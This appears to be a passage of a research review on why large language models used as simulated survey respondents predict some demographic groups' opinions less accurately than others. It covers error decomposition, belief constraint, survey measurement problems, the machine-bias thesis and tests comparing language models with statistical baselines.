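A model's error for a group can have several causes at once. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to separate them. For a model that learns from a sample of people, they split the expected error for each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same facts about each person. Bias is the loss from the difference between that predictor's answer and the model's typical answer, meaning its average over many possible training samples. Variance measures how much the model's answers move around this average when the training sample changes. The gap between two groups is then

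gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The parts add up this simply when the error is squared. When a prediction is scored only as right or wrong, noise and variance need extra weights, because a random change can turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

Suppose a model knows only which group a person belongs to, and predicts the probability that the person supports a policy. In group A, 90 percent support it, and the model typically predicts 85 percent. In group B, 60 percent support it, and the model typically predicts 70 percent. A new training sample would typically move the prediction by 1 point for group A and by 7 points for group B, which is smaller. The expected squared errors are:

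| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0900 | 0.2400 | 0.1500 |
| Bias | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| Variance | 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Total | 0.0926 | 0.2549 | 0.1623 |

Noise accounts for 92 percent of the gap, although the model's typical prediction for group B is wrong by ten points. This bias would be hard to notice from individual errors alone, but it would be the main concern for a researcher estimating the group's overall support.

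The causes discussed below affect different parts of the error:

| Cause | Part of the error |
|---|---|
| Groups have different base rates | Noise |
| The known traits reveal less about opinions in one group | Noise |
| People in one group change their answers more often | Noise |
| The training data contain few members of a group | Variance |
| The test data contain few members of a group | None of the three, but the measured error becomes unreliable |
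| The model has learned a stereotype | Bias |

Noise depends on what the researcher knows about each person, so asking more questions can reduce it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag proved that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal errors for both only if it is given more information or predicts less accurately than it could.

Researchers can rarely measure noise directly, because they do not have the best possible predictor to compare with. But noise cancels out when they compare two models that use the same facts about the same people. This clarifies what Kim and Lee's comparison can establish. If two methods have equal gaps, their combined gaps in bias and variance are equal, but not necessarily zero. For example, the two methods' gaps would match just as well if each lost 0.01 of AUC for Black respondents because it had learned mostly from white ones. (The theorem covers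 error rates and squared errors, so it applies to AUC only by analogy.)

Real data contain all three parts in different mixtures. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Their estimates suggested that more reviews of women's books could remove this gap entirely, which suggests that variance caused it. When they used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40 percent when the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated that 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Neither task involves opinions, but the same method can be used for opinion predictions. If a gap shrinks as the training sample grows, variance is part of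 the cause. Kim and Lee found that accuracy generally fell when they trained on less data, and repeating this experiment for each group separately would show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of respondents.

A prompted model learns from a huge body of internet text, and researchers cannot draw a new sample of such text to retrain it on. Because the model did not learn from the survey, a shortage of Black respondents in the survey does not make its predictions worse. The shortage only makes the measurement of the model's errors less reliable.

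### Lopsided opinions

The simplest source of noise is disagreement within a group. Groups whose members mostly agree are easier to predict than evenly split ones, as the earlier base-rate examples showed. Kim and Lee used AUC partly to avoid this effect, and their regression also allowed for how lopsided the answers were in each year. Their AUC was still highest on questions that nearly everyone answered the same way.

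Group size and base rates do not explain every gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag used a model to predict which intensive care patients would die, based on doctors' and nurses' notes. Hispanic patients made up only 3.4 percent of the sample, but the model's error was lowest for them. Its error was much higher for Black patients, although the two groups' death rates were almost the same, at 10.3 and 10.9 percent.

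### Opinions that fit together

A predictor can infer some of a person's opinions from others only if the opinions are related. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this relation "constraint" and defined it as how well one could predict a person's other attitudes from one attitude. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive taxes.

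Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of voters who had answered similar questions. The average correlation between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the voters. The average correlation between opinions and party preference was 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the voters. More educated people's opinions also seemed to be more closely connected to one another. Converse sorted voters by how well they understood the terms "liberal" and "conservative" and how much they used such ideas when talking about politics. The people at the top of both scales had almost seven more years of schooling than those at the bottom.

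Kim and Lee found the pattern we would expect from these findings. For scattered answers, their model's AUC rises with each level of education, from 0.853 for people without a high school degree to 0.888 for people with a graduate degree. The AUC of matrix factorization rises in the same order, from 0.839 to 0.876.

But constraint also depends on the subject. Converse asked about school desegregation and about fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.57 among the public, while answers to a similar pair correlated at 0.31 among the candidates. He concluded that ordinary voters organise their opinions more around visible social groups than around abstract principles. A group with little interest in ideology may therefore be quite predictable on some questions.

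Coppock and Green (2022) qualified the contrast between politicians and the public. Among political elites, they found no evidence of the dynamic constraint Converse had also described, in which changing one opinion forces a person to change others. They suggest that elites may hold matching opinions partly because others are more likely to chide them for inconsistency. A model can still predict one opinion from another if the two occur together, whether people reasoned their way to them or learned which ones their party expects.

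Kim and Lee's results also show that ideology is only part of what makes opinions predictable. How closely a question was linked to political ideology explained only about 5 percent of the variation in AUC across questions. The model did well, with an AUC of at least 0.85, on some questions about prayer and traditional gender roles that had little to do with ideology. It did poorly, with an AUC below 0.65, on two topics closely linked to ideology: whether the police treat racial groups differently and trust in the news media. Kim and Lee suggest that such opinions depend on a group's particular experiences. If the survey never asked about people's encounters with the police, no method can use that information, and its effect on their answers counts as noise.

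### What "liberal" and "conservative" tell a model

Ideology is one of the most common items in a demographic prompt, but it carries much less information about Black Americans than about white Americans. Jefferson (2024), in *The Curious Case of Black "Conservatives"*, used the American National Election Studies to investigate why many Black Americans call themselves conservative yet support the Democrats. According to Stanford CDDRL's summary of the results, *‘Black Conservatism’ and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts*, the correlation between party and ideology in 2016 was 0.73 among white respondents and 0.001 among Black respondents. In a linear prediction, ideology therefore explained 53 percent of the variation in party among white respondents (0.73 squared) and almost none among Black respondents.

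Some of this difference arises because most Black respondents were Democrats, and a correlation tends to be small when one variable hardly varies. But Jefferson also found that many Black respondents did not use the labels in the usual way. In 2012, 41 percent of Black respondents answered "don't know" when asked for their ideology, compared with 19 percent of white respondents. Thirty percent of Black respondents rated Barack Obama as conservative, and 29 percent rated his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, as liberal.

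Jefferson built a five-item scale of how well people could match the labels "liberal" and "conservative" to the parties and their candidates. Black respondents who scored high were less likely to call themselves conservative, and those who did were more likely to be Republicans. According to The Argument's *Black conservatives used to vote for Democrats. Will they always?*, calling oneself conservative was either unrelated to party or associated with being less Republican among those who scored lowest.

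Other researchers take the label "conservative" more literally. One argued in an interview with the Niskanen Center that many African Americans really are conservative, especially on religion, but that their sense of group identity keeps this from affecting which party they choose. Jefferson's results held when he controlled for religiosity, so they are harder to explain this way. Under either explanation, the label is a poor predictor of a Black respondent's party.

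The problem affects trained and prompted models differently. A model trained on survey answers can learn that the label means little for Black respondents and give it less weight. Its predictions for them will still be less accurate, but the added error is noise from having one fewer useful fact. A prompted model that takes "conservative" in its usual sense may predict Republican opinions for a Black Democrat. That error is bias, since the survey contains enough information to avoid it. The same flaw in a survey question can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on the method.

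### Answers that change

A model cannot reliably predict an answer that the respondent would not repeat. Converse used repeated interviews with the same Americans, about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their party loyalties were far more stable.

Converse thought the pattern fitted a mixture of two kinds of people: some with firm opinions, and others who answered at random. If a share s of people never change sides and the rest toss a fair coin each time, then

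share who repeat their answer = s + (1 − s) / 2

Setting this to 0.65 gives s = 0.30, so only three people in ten would have a firm opinion. Even a perfect predictor would get those three right and, on average, half of the other seven, for an accuracy of 0.65.

In this example, the best possible accuracy equals the retest ceiling, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. In general, it can be higher. If a person says "yes" with probability p on each occasion, independently, then

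chance of repeating the answer = p² + (1 − p)²

best chance of predicting it = p or 1 − p, whichever is larger

If someone answers "yes" 80 percent of the time, independently in each interview, their answers in two interviews match with probability 0.68. A predictor that always predicts "yes" matches their answer with probability 0.80. The retest ceiling is therefore a practical benchmark that a predictor can exceed. It also drops when people change their minds for good reasons between interviews, not only when they answer at random.

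If groups have different retest ceilings, an equally good model will still be more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose graduates repeat 85 percent of their answers when asked again and people without a degree repeat 75 percent, while a model predicts 68 percent of the graduates' answers and 60 percent of the others'. Accuracy differs by eight points, but dividing each group's accuracy by its own ceiling gives 0.80 for both. Some studies of digital twins make this kind of adjustment for their whole sample.

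The evidence that the stability of people's answers differs by education is indirect. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side after two years. He had no repeated interviews with them, so he based the estimate on how closely politicians' answers matched their votes in Congress. Politicians also differ from the public in many ways besides education. Converse did find that less educated people were less familiar with political ideas, and he attributed random answers to a lack of information, so a difference in stability is plausible. To settle the question for a silicon sample, a researcher would need to interview the same people twice, using the same questions the model answers, and report the results by education.

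### Small groups look worse

Even a perfect prediction of a group's opinions will not match a survey exactly, because the survey reaches only some of the group's members. Suppose exactly half of a group supports a policy, and a model predicts 50 percent. A random sample of n people will miss the true figure by an average of about

√(2/π) × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) ≈ 0.40 / √n

This gives:

| People in the sample | Average apparent error of a perfect prediction |
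|---|---|
| 21 | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points |

A study that compared 1,000 white respondents with 50 Native American respondents would find a gap of 4.3 points even if the model made no mistakes about either group. Asking more questions would not shrink this gap. Mean absolute error ignores the direction of each miss, so positive and negative misses do not cancel out, and the average over 100 questions would settle at the same 5.6 points for the smaller group. On a question that splits 90 to 10, the error for 50 people falls to 3.4 points.

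The effect is smaller but remains when the model makes real mistakes. If its prediction is off by 5 points for both groups, the average measured error is 5.0 points for the group with 1,000 respondents and 7.0 points for the group with 50. A researcher can correct for this by squaring the errors and subtracting the part expected from sampling alone, which is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of the group that gives the answer and n is the number of respondents.

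This inflation affects studies that compare a group's predicted and real percentages. It does not, on average, change the share of individuals predicted correctly. It also can't explain a gap between groups of similar size, such as Democrats and Republicans in a national survey.

For trained models, a small group also means more variance, so interviewing more of its members would help twice.

### When people disagree with one another

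In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, in which models judge texts instead of answering survey questions. They used four data sets in which people had rated the toxicity, offensiveness or politeness of online comments and emails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the same texts, each with three prompts. Brown and colleagues then tested whether the models agreed more often with raters of a particular gender, race or level of education.

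The differences were small. Scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means that a model's ratings agree equally often with both groups. The group with higher agreement also varied by data set. The models' ratings agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity data sets. Within a data set, all three models generally agreed more with the same group. Brown and colleagues concluded that the differences probably came from the texts or the pool of raters rather than the models. Disagreement among the human raters of a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would disagree with any one of them.

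The study supports the view that models have trouble where people are hard to predict, but it does not directly test demographic prompting. The models gave their own ratings rather than answering as someone else, so a model could pass this test and still produce caricatures when given a profile. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white raters into one group, which risks hiding errors, as in Gong and colleagues' study. As with the climate models, agreement among the three models could reflect similar training text.

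### When the survey puts a group at a disadvantage

This case has so far treated recorded answers as people's real opinions, but critics can reply that surveys measure some groups less accurately than others. Suppose a model predicts everyone's real opinion correctly, but the survey records the wrong answer for 5 percent of one group and 15 percent of another. The model's measured accuracy would be 95 percent for the first group and 85 percent for the second. That ten-point gap would come from errors in the survey data, not from a difference in how predictable the groups' opinions are.

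The wording of a question can have this effect. Yeung and Quek, in *Self-reported political ideology*, found in a national survey that Americans' understanding of "liberal" and "conservative" often departed from the standard definitions and varied between social groups. Two people who choose the same label may therefore mean different things by it. By this argument, the weak link between ideology and other answers among Black Americans comes partly from the question's wording, and their opinions may be consistent in terms that the survey did not use.

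Missing answers can also distort the comparison. Kim and Lee's model was less accurate on questions that many people had not answered, whether because they refused, did not know or were not asked. If one group says "don't know" more often, a model has less information about its members, and those who do answer may not be typical of the group. In 2021, only 17 percent of people invited to the General Social Survey took part at all, compared with a historical average of 72 percent. Kim and Lee found no drop in accuracy that year, but the answers they hid to test the model came from people who had responded, so the test can't show how well the model would predict people who had not.

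Researchers introduce further errors when they prepare the data. Kim and Lee reduced each answer to yes or no, usually counting "neither agree nor disagree" as "disagree". A group that often chose the neutral option would therefore appear more opposed than it was. Kim and Lee found no systematic difference in accuracy between questions with an odd number of options, which usually have a neutral one, and questions with an even number. But this check did not compare accuracy across groups of people.

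Kim and Lee also compared surveys with one another. In 579 cases, the General Social Survey and another national poll had asked what appeared to be the same question in the same year, and their percentages differed by 11.2 points on average. Small differences in wording may explain part of this, since Kim and Lee used software to help match the questions. Their model's retrodictions differed from the General Social Survey by 3.8 points on average, but from the other polls in those 579 cases by 11.3 points. If surveys disagree more about some groups than about others, the choice of survey could create or remove a subgroup gap. Kim and Lee compared the surveys only for the whole population, so their results don't show whether the disagreement varies by group.

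*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise is traditionally called irreducible because it comes from data collection rather than the learning process. The person who builds the model cannot reduce it, but a polling organisation can, by rewriting a confusing question, following up with people who did not respond or interviewing more members of a small group. If it replaced "liberal" and "conservative" with terms that all groups understood in the same way, predictions for Black respondents might improve even if the model and everyone's opinions stayed the same.

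## The case that errors fall on groups arbitrarily

A model can be more accurate for some groups than others even if it has no prejudice and every group is equally easy to predict. If it gives nearly the same answer for everyone, it will be accurate for whichever groups happen to hold that view, and those groups may change from one question to the next. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* and called the pattern machine bias.

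Boelaert and colleagues contrast machine bias with two older views, which they call "representativity" and "social bias" in the preprint of their article. Under representativity, which Argyle and colleagues' work supports, a well-prompted model reproduces the opinions of many kinds of people, so errors should be small for everyone. Under social bias, which draws on work such as Santurkar and colleagues', models favour particular groups, so predictions should be less accurate for the same groups on question after question. If machine bias is right, the errors are large and the groups with the least accurate predictions change with the topic. Boelaert and colleagues agree with the critics that models cannot yet replace survey respondents, but think the critics have probably given the wrong reason.

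### Nearly the same answer for everyone

Boelaert and colleagues used three waves of the World Values Survey, from 1995 to 2018, in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They chose four questions: how happy people are, where they place themselves between left and right, how often they attend religious services, and whether most people can be trusted. They divided respondents by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged rare combinations until every group had at least 20 members. This produced 687 groups, or 639 for the left–right question, which was not asked in one Russian wave.

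Each prompt was written as an interview in which the respondent had already given these facts, and the model supplied the last answer. The researchers either recorded the probability the model gave each option or had it write out an answer. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and an early OpenAI model, davinci-002, which they call GPT-3. They measured how far each group's predicted distribution was from the real one, using the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

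da Silva and colleagues, who later reproduced the work, summarise its three findings:

- **Strong bias.** Most predictions were mediocre or worse on a scale that ran from "very good" (a distance under 0.05) to "very bad" (over 0.30). A linear model that used the same demographic facts did better, and randomly shuffled survey answers did only slightly worse.
- **Low variance.** On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in Mixtral's answers.
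- **Errors that depend on the model's average answer.** The further a group's real answers lay from that average, the worse the prediction. This distance explained up to 95 percent of the variation in errors, and it mattered more than demographic traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

The average answer also moved from topic to topic, favouring different groups each time. The bias is "random" only in this sense, since a model can return exactly the same probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt.

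A small example shows how the loser can change. Group A is 35 points more favourable than group B to each of two policies, and the model ignores the difference:

| | Group A, real | Group B, real | Prediction for both | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 55% | 20% | 60% | 5 points | 40 points |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 35% | 30% | 40 points | 5 points |

A researcher who tested only the first policy would conclude that the model is biased against group B, while testing only the second would suggest a bias against group A. Averaging the errors across both policies would show no gap, because each group's mean error is 22.5 points. No single correction for group B would help, since its error is large on one policy and small on the other.

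If m is the fixed prediction and s_A and s_B are the groups' real percentages, the gap in errors has a limit:

| |m − s_A| − |m − s_B| | ≤ |s_A − s_B|

A fixed answer can therefore produce a large gap only between groups that really disagree. In the example, the gap reaches its limit of 35 points because both predictions fall outside the range between the two groups. A prediction midway between the groups would produce no gap.

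The 95 percent figure is largely a consequence of low variance, so it doesn't establish that the direction of the bias is arbitrary. If a model gave every group the same answer, each group's error would by definition equal its distance from that answer, and distance would explain 100 percent of the variation in error.

That claim rests on only four questions, so a consistent tendency to favour one group could easily look like one that changes from question to question. Suppose a model favours one group over another on three quarters of all questions. The chance that four randomly chosen questions would include at least one favouring each group is 1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴, or 68 percent.

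### Differences assigned to the wrong groups

In September 2026, da Silva and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in *Population Fidelity* and extended it to newer models. Their code reproduced the published results from the original model outputs. When they ran Mixtral again, the errors based on option probabilities were practically the same on all four questions, but the average error based on written answers rose by 0.052 on religious attendance and fell by 0.135 on trust. The second run differed only in random sampling, a compressed copy of the model and the software that ran it, so technical details unrelated to any social group can evidently change the errors substantially.

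The researchers then separated three things a silicon sample has to get right. Let d be the Wasserstein distance, sᵢ the survey's distribution of answers for group i, and mᵢ the model's.

**Accuracy** is one minus the average distance between each group's predicted and real answers:

accuracy = 1 − average of d(sᵢ, mᵢ)

**Adaptability** compares the amount of difference between groups. The researchers take the median distance over all pairs of groups, once for the model and once for the survey, and divide:

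A = median of d(mᵢ, mⱼ) / median of d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The model compresses the differences if the ratio is below 1 and amplifies them if it is above 1. The adaptability score is the smaller of A and 1/A, so halving the real differences lowers the score as much as doubling them.

**Structure** measures whether the differences between groups follow the same order of size in the silicon sample as in the survey. It is the rank correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances, with negative values set to zero. For example, if young and old Germans differ more than employed and retired ones in the survey, they should also differ more in the silicon sample.

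The overall Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean of the three (their product raised to the power 1/3), so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three equal groups whose average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6:

| Hypothetical model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
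| Moves the groups' averages to 3.3, 5 and 6.7 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Swaps the answers of the second and third groups | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

All three models match the whole population's answers exactly and have almost the same accuracy, yet only one preserves which groups resemble each other.

The 164 real tests covered GPT-5.6 Terra, the two Mixtral runs and six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. The median accuracy score was about 0.83, but the median structure score was only about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the tests.

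The baseline that ignores demographics matched or beat the model's accuracy in 157 cases, scoring between 0.85 and 0.92 depending on the question. It had an advantage because it used the real average. The models had each group's country, age and education, but this information rarely made up for an error in their predicted average.

These results support part of the machine-bias thesis and revise another part. Da Silva and colleagues found that the newer models, as their developers released them, compressed group differences in 43 of 52 cases, including every case on happiness and left–right position. The models amplified the differences in the other nine, all on religious attendance or trust. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. More variation between groups therefore didn't bring the simulated groups much closer to the real pattern, so low variance is only part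 of the problem.

Further training on survey answers did not solve the problem. The researchers trained the six open models on German or Mexican answers to other World Values Survey questions, and the overall score fell slightly on average. Training on Mexican answers moved the predictions for Mexico closer to the country's average, by 0.038, but did not improve the overall score within Mexico. In the example above, this would mean shifting the nearly fixed answer without separating the groups. The trained models account for 96 of the 164 cases, so the headline medians partly reflect models that few pollsters would use.

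Sampling noise also lowers the structure score. The groups have about 39 respondents on average, so even a perfect model would not score 1. But noise cannot explain all of the failure. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra's overall score was 0.73. No model's accuracy on that question exceeded 0.83 when the models wrote out their answers, so Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.46. In the same test, four of the six open models, as released, had an overall score of zero.

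Terra's result suggests that better models may assign differences less arbitrarily. Compared with the original GPT-3 answers, its overall score was higher on happiness, religious attendance and trust, but lower on left–right position. When the researchers repeated the comparison within demographic categories such as retired people, Terra had the better structure score in 109 of 120 cases but the better adaptability score in only 25. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what caused the improvement. Terra was also no more accurate than the demographics-free baseline on any of the four questions.

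The structure score can miss a reversal in the order of groups because it compares distances, which have no direction. If a model swapped the answers of the first and third groups (at 4 and 6) in the three-group example, it would reverse which was more favourable, but the pairwise distances would fit the same pattern and structure would remain 1. A low score is good evidence that a model has misplaced the differences between groups, but it does not show whether the model's predictions are worse for the same groups each time.

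### Why other studies find exaggerated differences

Compression seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose stereotyping index showed that traits determine simulated answers more strongly than real ones. Their study differs from the machine-bias experiments in several ways:

| | Machine-bias experiments | Chen and colleagues, General Social Survey | Chen and colleagues, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
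| Questions | Happiness, left–right position, religious attendance, trust | 10, including moral issues, gender roles and confidence in institutions | 16, including immigration, corruption, religion and morality |
| Politics in the profile | None | Political views and party | None |
| Other traits | Country, year, sex, age, education, employment, marital status | Age, sex, race, education, region | Country, age, sex, education, urban or rural |
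| Prompt | Interview; option probabilities or a written answer | A single answer or a stated probability for each option | A single answer or a stated probability for each option |
| Measure | Distance between groups' answers | Share of variation that lies between groups | Share of variation that lies between groups |
| Usual result | Differences too small | Differences too large | Differences too large |

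Party labels probably explain some of the conflict. Describing someone as a strong Republican gives a model an obvious cue for questions about banks or gender roles, whereas marital status suggests little about trust. But party can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration on the World Values Survey, where the profiles had no political information.

The measures can give conflicting results even for the same predictions, because the stereotyping index also rises when simulated groups are too uniform. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another of equal size favour a policy, group membership explains 4 percent of the variation in their answers. If a model instead predicts 100 percent and 85 percent, the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 15, an adaptability ratio of 0.75, but membership explains 8 percent of the variation in the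 predicted answers.

Real models make groups too uniform in this way. Li and colleagues compared answers on abortion and immigration within many demographic subgroups of the American National Election Studies, and found that GPT-4 and Llama models concentrated too heavily on each subgroup's most common answer. This uniformity can explain why the index is positive when the distances between groups are small, but not cases where the groups' averages move too far apart. In those cases, the choice of question and prompt matters. Da Silva and colleagues found both compression and amplification with a single set of profiles, and warn that the balance between the two depends partly on whether researchers use option probabilities or written answers.

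### Which traits change the answers

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested how much each trait in a profile contributes. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 5,441 profiles with eight traits each and asked it ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on topics such as refugees, gun regulation and income inequality.

For each trait, they checked whether a simulated subgroup resembled its real counterpart more than it resembled the other real subgroups. Simulated Democrats, for example, should be closer to real Democrats than to real Republicans. If D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions of answers, the conditioning gain for a trait is

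gain = average D(simulated group, other real groups) − average D(simulated group, same real group)

A gain of zero means the simulated differences do not track the real ones. A perfect simulation would have a gain equal to the average divergence between the real groups.

| Trait | Divergence between real groups | Conditioning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Party | 0.078 | 0.062 |
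| Political interest | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Church attendance | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Age | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Race | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Discusses politics | 0.016 | 0.000 |

Only ideology and party have a substantial gain. Gender could hardly have had one, because women and men gave similar answers. Real racial groups differed as much as people with different levels of political interest, but GPT-4.1-mini's predictions captured none of that pattern. The zero gain for race could mean that the model gave every racial group the same answers or that it gave them different answers that matched the wrong groups. Either would fit the machine-bias account.

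The sampling method makes it harder for the test to show an effect of race, however. Chapala and colleagues drew each trait independently, so their simulated Black respondents had the same mix of parties as everyone else, while real Black respondents are mostly Democrats. The profiles therefore left out part of the real racial difference. A study that used each person's actual combination of traits might find a larger gain.

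Removing traits altogether worsened the fit to the whole sample's answers. The average divergence rose from 0.090 with the full profile to 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology or party, and 0.265 with no profile. The other six traits therefore improved the overall distribution of predictions, even though they did little to distinguish the right groups from one another. The machine-bias experiments used a different survey and different models, but their profiles left out ideology and party, the two traits that most affected GPT-4.1-mini's predictions.

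When a trait gives a model so little guidance, errors can easily change direction. The reversal on Black Americans' climate views, for example, came from changing what else the prompt contained. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, a Llama model was less accurate for women than for men in Chile but not in the United States, even after the researchers adjusted for how well a random forest predicted each group. The type of failure can also vary by survey. GPT-5.4-nano produced unrealistic people on the American election survey, but on the World Values Survey, Kumagae and Kaneko found its simulated people about as close to real respondents as another human sample would be.

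### Gaps that keep coming back

Most studies find larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats, which critics of the thesis can cite as evidence that errors are not arbitrary. Verasight's test of GPT-5.4 is an exception, but there would be many more exceptions if errors fell on groups arbitrarily.

Chapala and colleagues' results suggest that the gap recurs because models lean towards socially desirable answers. For each of nine questions, they classified one answer as socially desirable, meaning that people generally regard it as inclusive or supportive. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more the models' answers leaned towards it than real respondents' answers did. The average lean was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a model with this lean will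 tend to be closer to Democrats' opinions, even if it gives the same answer for everyone.

A nearly fixed answer therefore doesn't have to produce arbitrary gaps. It will predict some groups less accurately than others, and which groups those are depends on the answer's position. If the position varies without a pattern, the worst-predicted groups change, as Boelaert and colleagues describe. If it usually lies to the left, the mechanism of machine bias produces a social bias. Both seem to happen. GPT-4.1-mini leaned strongly towards the desirable answer on racial diversity (0.43) but slightly away from it on gender roles (−0.05), and Llama-3.1-70B leaned away from it on gay marriage (−0.17).

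Other errors recur across models. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compares simulated and survey-reported contact with supporters of each party. All the models underestimated contact with Democrats for Hispanic people, people aged 45 to 59 and people with at least a bachelor's degree. This is evidence that errors do not vary arbitrarily between models. It is weaker evidence about whether they vary between topics, because contact with partisans is a single topic.

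*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports a different consistent error. On a questionnaire about moral values, Llama and Qwen models overestimated Republicans' positions and underestimated Democrats', and they exaggerated the differences more than human guessers did. A fixed answer cannot explain this error, because the models gave the two parties different answers that were too far apart.

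The thesis is more convincing for traits such as race and age, which gave GPT-4.1-mini little guidance, than for party. Boelaert and colleagues could not have found a recurring party gap in their experiment, because they defined none of their 687 groups by party.

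## Tests that separate the explanations

A language model might predict Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats' because it learned a caricature of Republicans, because Republicans' answers are harder to predict, or because it gives nearly everyone the same answer and that answer is more common among Democrats. The gap could be the same size in all three cases, so measuring it more precisely would not identify the cause. Two kinds of test can help distinguish these explanations. In a comparator test, researchers give a statistical model the same facts about the same people and compare its accuracy with the language model's in each group. In an intervention test, they give the language model more information about people, or train it on new data, and check whether the gap changes.

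The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Comparator test | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| The models cause the gaps | The comparator's gap is smaller than the language model's | Training on each group's real answers shrinks the gap |
| The survey data cause the gaps | Both methods have about the same gap | Training raises accuracy for everyone but leaves much of the gap; more facts about each person can shrink it |
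| Errors fall on groups arbitrarily | The gaps differ, in a direction that changes from question to question | The worst-predicted group changes with the model, the prompt or the training |

In a comparator test, the quantity of interest is the excess gap:

excess gap = language model's gap − comparator's gap

If a language model is 9 points more accurate for one group than for another, and the comparison method is 6 points more accurate for the same group, the excess gap is 3 points. Kim and Lee found almost no excess gap when they compared their model with matrix factorization on scattered answers. Huang and Lee used an ordered logit as a benchmark for overall accuracy, and Chen and colleagues used a lookup table, but overall accuracy does not reveal the excess gap.

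### Chile and the United States

In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro compared four language models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-13b and Mistral) with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The predictions covered votes in the 2020 US presidential election, the second round of Chile's 2021 presidential election and Chile's 2022 referendum on a new constitution, as well as opinions on abortion in both countries. The American data came from the ANES and the Chilean data from a survey by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a research centre. Each prompt included traits such as age, education, religion, ideology and party, five example respondents, and an instruction to reason step by step.

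The researchers then divided each language model's accuracy by the forest's:

relative accuracy = language model's accuracy / random forest's accuracy

If a group's answers are hard to predict, both methods should do badly and the ratio should stay about the same. A low ratio would point to the language model. Llama-13b performed best overall:

| Question | Llama-13b | Random forest | Relative accuracy |
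|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote, US | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Presidential vote, Chile | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Abortion, US | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Abortion, Chile | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Constitution, Chile | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Relative accuracy also varied between groups. In Chile, it was lower for women, older people, and people with less education or a lower social class. In both countries, it was lower for centrists than for people on the left or right, even though the forest was also less accurate for centrists. Taken at face value, these results mean that Llama-13b caused a large part of the gaps.

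However, the researchers tested the forest on the same people it had learned from. They meant its score to be an upper limit on accuracy, but a forest can store individual answers, even unpredictable ones. Suppose that traits partly reveal the opinions of group A, while group B answers at random. A language model gets 65 percent of group A right and 50 percent of group B. A forest tested on new people scores the same, so relative accuracy (the model's accuracy divided by the forest's) is 1.00 in both groups, and the survey data explain the whole gap. Tested on its own training data, the forest might get 95 percent right in both groups. Relative accuracy would then be 0.68 for group A and 0.53 for group B, and the language model would seem to cause the gap.

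The forest's accuracy of 0.97 on abortion in Chile suggests that it stored answers. Llama-13b's raw accuracy on abortion was 9 points lower in Chile than in the United States, but its relative accuracy was 33 points lower. If the forest had scored 0.70 in Chile, as it did in the United States, Llama-13b's relative accuracy there would have been 0.74 instead of 0.54. The forest is not a true upper limit for distributions either, since Llama-13b's predicted distribution on abortion in the United States was closer to the real one than the forest's (similarity of 0.89 versus 0.73).

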